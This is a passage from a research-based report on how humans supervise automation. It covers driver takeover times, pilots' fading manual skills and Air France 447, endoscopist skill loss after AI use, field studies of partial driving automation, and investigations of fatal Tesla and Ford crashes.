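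The stronger claim, that every increase in automation brings a larger penalty when the automation fails, is unproven for skilled crews in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning have not shown that the penalty is absent there either, but their results give designers a reason not to assume that removing automation will make a control room safer.

### Taking over a car

Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel long before they understand the traffic around them. Researchers usually measure takeover time from when the car asks the driver to take control, or the hazard appears, until the driver steers, brakes or switches the system off. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of cars with Level 2 automation or higher, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car going 110 kilometres an hour travels about 80 metres in that time.

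An average across such different studies is not a safe estimate of how long any one driver will need to take over. People took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers on real roads may go months without a takeover. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take over in a simulator without any emergency, some needed about 2 seconds and others more than 25.

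A driver can take over quickly and still respond poorly. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with less warning reacted sooner, partly because they looked around less before acting, but their responses were generally worse.

Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people take to build a picture of the traffic. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, people placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated how fast each was going relative to their own. Placement improved with longer clips until about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

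Gripping the wheel is a single practised movement, and a driver can do it in response to a sound without knowing what is wrong. Understanding the traffic takes longer, because the driver has to look in several directions and remember what was there. Judging speed takes longer still, since one glance shows where a car is but not how quickly it is approaching. If a car in the next lane is 60 metres behind and closing at 30 kilometres an hour, it may seem far enough away in the mirror, but it will draw level in about seven seconds.

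These clips may overstate the time needed for a particular takeover, since a driver who only has to brake for a stopped lorry does not need to know the speed of every car nearby. To change lanes instead, the driver has to know whether the next lane is free and will stay free.

Steering also takes time to settle. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before they held the car steadily in its lane. Measuring only the time until drivers touched the wheel would have missed nearly all of this delay.

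A Level 2 driver who has been watching the road should already know most of what is happening around the car. But the car may not ask them to take over, so they may first have to notice the problem themselves. It is uncertain how much they will have seen by then. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings on partial automation, with some studies finding that drivers glanced away from the road much more often while the system was on.

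## How flying and driving skill fades without practice

A supervisor who notices a problem and understands it still needs the skill to deal with it. A pilot may fly better than the autopilot when the airline installs it, but worse ten years later after hardly flying by hand. In the invented example of 10,000 situations, the person made 5 errors in 100 unusual situations and the machine made 40. If the person's skill faded until they made 45, taking over would do more harm than good, even though the machine had not changed.

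People who rely on an autopilot see little evidence that their own skill is fading. A smooth flight shows pilots how well the autopilot flies, but not how well they would have flown themselves. When they judge whether they would do better than the autopilot, their self-confidence may therefore rest on how well they flew years ago.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Bainbridge predicted that manual skill would fade without use, but some parts last much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, including about 620 in the previous year, but they seldom flew by hand.

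The researchers distinguished hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognising faults. In a simulator, they removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and then by hand without it. In another part of the test, they also had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight computer and its map.

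| Task in Casner and colleagues' simulator | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| *Flying by hand without the flight director, on arrival* | |
| Staying on course | 1 of 48 |
| Keeping within 10 knots of the assigned speed | 7 of 48 |
| Keeping within 300 feet of the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 |
| *Navigating without the flight computer* | |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
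| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

With the autopilot on, the pilots missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds and 1 of 48 assigned altitudes, which was not significantly better than when they flew by hand. They flew less accurately by hand in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds. But their more serious errors were in navigation, where only one pilot made no mistakes.

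Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the first beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the beacons. But they lost track of what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then did not descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot flying this way has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

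The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults and then made some instruments give false readings. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter. All five who didn't check strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

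Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar faults.

The pilots still used their hand-eye skills at every take-off and landing, whereas none of them still practised navigating by beacon. This difference may not fully explain why their hand-eye skills lasted. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying altogether for four months and then tested them again. Hand-eye skills had survived well, but the pilots' memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

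Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots, so their experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much each had declined. They also asked about the pilots' thoughts in the same way as in *Thoughts in Flight*, and those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56). Pilots who follow along while the computer navigates may be practising as they watch, which could explain why some had kept more skill than others. But something else might make a pilot both inattentive and bad at navigating, and with only 16 pilots the true correlation could plausibly be from about .1 to .8.

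### Recent practice

Hand-eye skills last well but decline without practice. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann published a study in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots, who make many more landings. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues had also found a link between airline pilots' handling of the aircraft and their recent flying.

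Casner and colleagues found no significant link between practice and handling in the arrival and approach. This does little to contradict the evidence that skill fades, because they counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, and a pilot can fly noticeably less smoothly without straying 300 feet from the intended altitude. The fleet comparison also has a weakness, because long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in more than how often they land.

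### Whether people notice the loss

Pilots who know they are rusty can compensate, for example by leaving the autopilot on during a difficult approach. To find out whether pilots know, researchers would have to ask them to predict their own performance and then test them. Casner and colleagues asked pilots only how much they practised, so their study doesn't show whether pilots know when they are rusty. The results do suggest that practice with puzzling instruments could make pilots more confident without making them better at diagnosing faults.

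Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistance can speed up skill loss and keep people from noticing it, because their results stay good. This is a plausible prediction from earlier research on automation, but they did not measure how badly pilots judge themselves.

Airlines do not always know how well their pilots fly by hand either. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report, describes a survey of about two dozen airlines in which 30 per cent of respondents admitted that their knowledge of this was limited. The survey was small and relied on self-reporting. The report also cites data from one large airline, where 25 to 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their landings were not necessarily classed as bad, so a pilot could repeat the habit for years without being told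 about it.

Airline pilots return regularly to a simulator, where an instructor may notice a decline, but most car drivers never take another practical test. A driver who leaves motorways to a Level 2 system still steers around town, which should preserve basic control of the car, but gets less practice at reading fast traffic and planning lane changes. Judging by pilots, those skills would fade first, though driving may differ from flying.

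### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Soon after 2:10 a.m. (UTC), ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds dropped, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling.

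One copilot took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected it with large, rapid movements while also pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot said that they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend. The first copilot lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. The speed displays were correct again within about a minute of the first fault. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

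The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and he did not recognise the stall either. By then the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected their readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose had been a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

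The copilot's control movements were much too large for an aircraft at that height, which shows a lack of skill. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill degradation and cites this missing training. But missing training is better evidence that the pilots never learned the skill than that they lost it. Nobody knows how well either copilot would have handled the same failure earlier in his career.

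The crew were also confused, and better handling skills would not have fixed that. Neither copilot mentioned the stall. Many messages appeared, but none indicated that the speed readings disagreed. At times the flight director indicated a climb, and the investigators thought the copilot might have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. A pilot who believed that would have pulled the nose up even if he had excellent control of the aircraft.

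Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to use the emergency manoeuvre for this, and most of those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. False airspeed readings also misled the pilots in an experiment by Casner and colleagues, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. They had reason to expect trouble, however, because they were in an experiment.

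### Endoscopists who began using AI

A study of doctors comes closer to a direct test, because it compares their unaided performance before and after they had regular help from a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres, where endoscopists search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

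In the three months or so before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the system. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

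Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance was part of the cause. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to searching less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI help. If a similar habit carried over to work without AI, the doctors had lost attention more than skill and might regain it quickly.

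The study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so it could not rule out the effect of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, possibly in part because those starting rates were high by chance.

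With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still less than they had previously found without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI's help or the patients and working conditions had changed. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

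In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. A study by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls its findings a reassuring signal.

If the Polish result holds up, it also makes it harder to compare people with machines fairly. Trials often test the same doctors with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, such trials will make the AI look more helpful than it is. An airline that compared its autopilot with pilots who rarely fly by hand would overrate the autopilot in the same way.

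### What regulators advise

The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, occasionally for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for an entire flight. It says the captain should decide when this is sensible, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The agency advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas of manual hours unless scientific evidence supports them.

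In its guidance, the FAA treats manual flying as a thinking skill as well as a physical one. It recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of systems switched off, including the flight director. This fits Casner and colleagues' view that following the flight director by hand is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. The FAA also wants simulator sessions to include surprises, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that these may not reveal their real skill. The guidance is advisory, but US rules separately require airline pilots to train in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings and in recovering from a stall.

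The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about practice with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also advisory, EASA encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but asks airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

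EASA also advises airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether manual practice is making flights less precise. That would give pilots and airlines some of the feedback they otherwise lack. But Halldale reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the same data will show them straying outside the limits. Less experienced pilots, who have the most to learn, also tend to practise less.

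## What happens on real roads

Researchers have also put cameras and recorders in cars and followed ordinary drivers for weeks. A simulator session lasts an hour or two, which is too short to show what people do once they are used to a system.

### The first month with a partly automated car

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars to use as their own for a month, and filmed them. In an early trial, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. After a month they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (These are corrected figures. The researchers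 found mistakes in how they had coded the Volvo video, and recoded all of it.)

A ratio of 17 is a large change, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour became. If people hardly ever let go of the wheel in the first days, a modest amount of hands-off driving later would produce a large ratio. One or two people in a group of ten could also account for much of the change.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on a later analysis of 29 people who each drove a 2017 S90 for four weeks. On highways, they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. People in the two earlier groups were more distracted with the system on in the second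 half of their month than in the first. Those in the last group changed little, but they were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system.

The last group had improved lane centring and attention reminders. The researchers had also started recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, so they could not say whether the software caused the difference.

Drivers in these studies chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they already wanted to eat a sandwich. Using the system this way is still reliance, but it differs from letting attention drift because the car is driving well. The rise over the month could reflect either, since drivers may have been learning that the system made it easier to eat.

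### What drivers learned from Autopilot's warnings

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. The participants drove 2020 Tesla Model 3s for a month, after half an hour of instruction and an hour's practice on the road. The cars ran software versions from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3.

Autopilot in these cars monitored the driver's attention only through the turning force on the steering wheel. When it detected none for a while, it showed a silent message and a flashing blue light. A driver who did nothing for about 15 seconds usually heard a tone, and then more tones. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked them out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

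The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. The drivers ended 98 per cent of these warnings before they became audible.

| Warnings in Mueller and colleagues' study | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
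| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

(The rates are statistical estimates that allow for differences between drivers.)

Silent warnings rose by 26 per cent and escalations fell by 64 per cent because drivers had learned roughly how long the silent stage lasted and how little it took to end it, so they could do something else until the light flashed. By the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended. Around silent warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points since the first week. Time spent looking off the road and on activities unrelated to driving had each risen by 9 points.

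In about half of the silent warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor. The share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80 per cent in the first week to 43 per cent in the fourth. Combined with the rates in the table, this means that warnings with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while warnings with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. Within the overall rise of a quarter, drivers therefore seem to have got better at satisfying the sensor when holding the wheel, but to have let go of it far more often.

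One person had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects that driver's behaviour. The researchers analysed behaviour only during warnings and in the ten seconds on either side, so their analysis doesn't show how attention changed over whole trips. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car. Drivers with newer software, which also uses a cabin camera, may not be able to do the same things.

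Each nudge told the drivers that they had satisfied the car, but not whether they would have noticed a stopped lorry.

### Evidence that drivers stay vigilant

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2019), reached a more reassuring conclusion. It recorded 21 Teslas over 323,384 miles, 112,427 of them with Autopilot on. Of the 18,928 Autopilot disengagements it examined, it classed 8,682 as responses to a tricky situation, which came to one for every 9.2 miles of daytime Autopilot driving. It concluded that the drivers used Autopilot a great deal and remained "functionally vigilant", meaning that they still detected and handled the situations that needed them.

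This measure has an advantage over tracking where drivers look or whether their hands are on the wheel. A driver may look away often and still look back whenever it matters, and experienced users may know fairly well when it does. A supervisor's job is to take over in time, and these drivers did so thousands of times.

But the researchers found the tricky situations by looking at disengagements, and there was no disengagement if a driver missed a hazard and nothing happened. The sample therefore consists mostly of hazards that drivers noticed, so it cannot show what share of all hazards they noticed.

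The distance was also too short to say much about serious crashes. American roads have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so even a system that made fatal crashes ten times as common would probably have none in 112,427 miles. Fridman and colleagues cautioned against drawing conclusions about safety from their data.

Having a problem every 9.2 miles may also have kept the Tesla drivers alert. At that rate, a driver on a motorway has something to do about every eight or nine minutes and is regularly reminded that the car makes mistakes. The driver in the study by Corcoran and colleagues, who had to act once in 150 to 250 miles, got far fewer reminders. Parasuraman's gauge experiments suggest that the Tesla drivers might have been less vigilant with a better Autopilot.

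In a later study by some of the same MIT group, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared where drivers looked just before and just after they switched Autopilot off. With Autopilot on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving, and they did not make up for it with longer looks ahead. Both MIT findings can be true of the same driver, who looks away more but nearly always does so without consequence.

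### Two fatal Autopilot crashes

Studies of a few dozen drivers will almost never include a fatal crash, so evidence about fatal crashes comes from investigators. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was approaching a fork on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The car drifted left out of its lane into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit. No longer following another vehicle, it sped up towards its set speed and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour, killing the driver.

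The NTSB's 2020 report found that Autopilot had steered the car into the triangle because of the system's limitations. The sensor detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and the driver neither braked nor steered. Phone records showed that a game was active. The board attributed his lack of response to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It said Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed. The impact was worse because an earlier crash had flattened the cushion in front of the barrier and the state had not repaired it.

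This driver had told his family that the car had steered towards that barrier before, and data from the car recorded a similar event about a month earlier, which he had corrected. Telling him about the limit would therefore have added little. The records don't show which kind of error he made. He may have thought that the car would get it right that morning, or that he would catch it again, which would be an appraisal error. Or he may have known that he ought to be steering there and kept playing anyway, which would be an intent error.

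On 1 March 2019, a lorry pulled across the path of a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida. The driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for most of that time. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 69 miles an hour, killing him. A Tesla driver had died in much the same way in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to handle crossing traffic reliably, but let drivers use it on roads with crossing traffic.

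The NTSB blamed both the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it again attributed to overreliance. Ten seconds of automated driving is too short for a vigilance decrement or for the gradual loss of situational awareness that comes from long passive watching, so the crash is more consistent with a driver who switched the system on and promptly turned to something else.

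### The 2023 recall

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than two years investigating crashes of this kind. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had on US roads, to make drivers pay more attention when using Autopilot, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). The recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

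NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. Foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of these an attentive driver would have seen it for at least five seconds. That is ample time to brake or steer, so those drivers were either not looking or, like some participants in Victor and colleagues' experiment, waiting for the car to act.

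On the same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

These crashes show that the failures seen on the test track also happen on real roads, where they can be fatal. Like Gawron's list of aircraft accidents, the crashes cannot show how often supervisors fail to respond.

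### Ford BlueCruise

The best-documented recent cases involve Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped highways while a camera checks where the driver is looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, each involving a 2022 Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise 1.0, the newest version for that car at the time.

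On the night of 24 February 2024, one of them was doing about 75 miles an hour on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead had come upon it suddenly and changed lanes in time.

Above 65 miles an hour, the Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for vehicles it had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid false alarms. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention this limit. The automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford did not expect it to recognise a stationary vehicle at that speed in the dark. A driver who had read the manual carefully could therefore have driven for years without knowing that stopping for a stationary car at motorway speed was almost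 entirely up to them.

The driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, never for longer than 0.4 seconds. The car's monitoring system restarted its five-second timer whenever it detected a forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds, so it rated him as attentive up to the impact.

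Glances like these are little help in spotting something unexpected. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57 per cent of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious.

The board concluded that the driver was distracted and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance. Distraction alone would not prove overreliance, since people in ordinary cars also crash while looking at navigation screens. The board pointed to the repeated long looks away, the two warnings, and signs that the driver, who had covered more than 11,000 miles in the car, understood the system. He might have watched the road better without BlueCruise. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the month-long studies found that drivers were distracted like this more often with a system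 on.

Overreliance is harder to isolate in the other crash. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing both drivers. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. The NTSB estimated that its driver's blood alcohol had been about twice the legal limit. A picture from the cabin camera showed her holding what looked like a phone above the wheel, and the monitoring system classified this as looking at the road. The board listed alcohol, the phone, overreliance and speed, possibly worsened by cannabis, and did not estimate how much each had contributed. A drunk driver holding a phone might well have hit those cars in a vehicle with no automation.

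### When "the system was engaged" is not enough

Reports of fatal crashes continued through 2026. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two from October 2025, in Arizona and Florida, in which a Tesla stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. Electrek had matched both to redacted federal filings. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more from the same kind of record. FSD is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla system that also handles traffic signals and lane changes but is still Level 2.

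A manufacturer has to file such a report if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash and the crash killed someone, set off an airbag or met one of a few other conditions. The rule is sensible because it stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. But a car at 70 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, and the driver may have taken over before the crash. When a car stops on a freeway, the software may have braked for no reason, the car may have broken down, or the system may have been slowing because the driver no longer responded. Only the last suggests that the driver had stopped supervising, and even then the cause could be illness.

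Videos give more direct evidence that some drivers stop supervising altogether. In September 2026 a member of Congress asked the government to act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD, citing an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he also asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards against drivers who cover the camera or hide their eyes. A driver who falls asleep is relying on the car too much, but the videos don't show how often this happens, since people film what is striking and a few of the videos may be staged.

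A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how misleading the word "engaged" can be. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran straight across a T-junction on a residential street and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver told police he had passed out while using the car's driver assistance. It sounded as if the system had failed while he was unable to supervise it.

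NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms from the car's data that FSD was engaged, but adds that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone. Investigators also found searches on his phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid", The Next Web reports. Police arrested him for manslaughter, and by mid-July he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

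In Katy, the driver had not left the speed to the machine, so its being engaged does not establish overreliance. If he pressed the accelerator on purpose because he found the car too slow, he was rejecting the speed it had set, which is closer to disuse. If he lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, he made no choice about reliance. He could also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do.

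A driver can also override the system and still rely on it too much. In 2019 the driver of a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, reached down for a dropped phone with Autopilot on. His foot was on the accelerator, which stopped the car from braking by itself. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it. The driver later testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way. He was still counting on the speed control he had overridden, which makes this a mode error as well as overreliance. In 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible.

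Early accounts of a crash can be wrong about whether the automation was on. After two men died in a Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, local officials said nobody had been in the driver's seat. NTSB (2021) tests with a similar car showed that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, was not available on that stretch of road. The NTSB later reported that someone had been in the driver's seat and that the car had reached 67 miles an hour.

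To classify a crash as overreliance, an investigator needs to know that the system was doing the task that went wrong, that the driver was leaving the task to it, and that an attentive driver would probably have done better. Recorded data on pedals, steering and gaze provided most of this information in San Antonio, but an investigator can learn almost none of it from a federal database entry showing that a system was in use.

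### Crash rates

Even a complete set of investigations would leave out the crashes that automation prevents. If partial automation prevents more crashes than overreliance causes, drivers could be safer with it even though they supervise it badly. Researchers have to compare crash rates to find out.

IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. In the insurance claims HLDI used, Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. The BMWs also showed a benefit from the emergency systems, but no statistically significant extra benefit from partial automation.

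Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police-reported crashes in 17 states, counting only the kinds that partial automation might prevent. In this analysis, ProPILOT Assist looked better at first.

| Nissan Rogues, compared with those without crash-avoidance features | Front-to-rear crash rate |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
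| The same plus ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

The last two rows imply that cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 17 per cent fewer of these crashes than cars with everything except lane centring (0.38 ÷ 0.46 = 0.83). But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where people seldom use the system and it often does not work, so something else about the cars or their owners must have produced at least part of it. Headlights may be one cause, since the differences were greatest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good enough headlights.

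Neither dataset shows whether the system was on at the time of the crash, and this could hide a real effect. Suppose that drivers use a system for a fifth of their motorway miles and that it prevents a fifth of the crashes in those miles. Their motorway crash rate would then fall by only 4 per cent, and a change that small is easy to miss in either direction. The cars were also five to eleven years old when the study came out. Its results are better evidence that older systems brought no large benefit than that partial automation makes no difference.

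Tesla can tell whether its systems were on, and the figures it publishes are much more favourable. Its executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Reuters investigation found that the company had counted only crashes in which airbags deployed for cars with FSD, but compared them with all US crashes, including minor bumps. If airbags deployed in one crash out of five, a car exactly as safe as the average would look five times safer on this comparison. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars of any make have more equipment that prevents crashes. Two senators have asked NHTSA whether it has checked the claim.

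Even if crashes were counted fairly, road type would distort the comparison, because people use partial automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In an invented example, there is 1 crash per million miles on motorways and there are 3 on other roads, and the system makes no difference to either rate. Motorways account for 90 per cent of the miles driven with the system active, but only 30 per cent of the miles driven without it. The crash rate per million miles is then 1.2 with the system (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) and 2.4 without it (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3). The system looks twice as safe as manual driving even though it has prevented no crashes. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published Autopilot figures for road type, he attributed much of the apparent advantage to the lower crash rates on freeways.

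The drivers differ as well. In the IIHS owner survey, the users of each system differed in age and sex, both of which are related to crash risk. Drivers also switch a system off when the road gets difficult, as those in the MIT study did thousands of times. The hardest driving then counts as manual, and a crash during it counts against the human unless it happens soon enough after the takeover that the rules still attribute it to the system.

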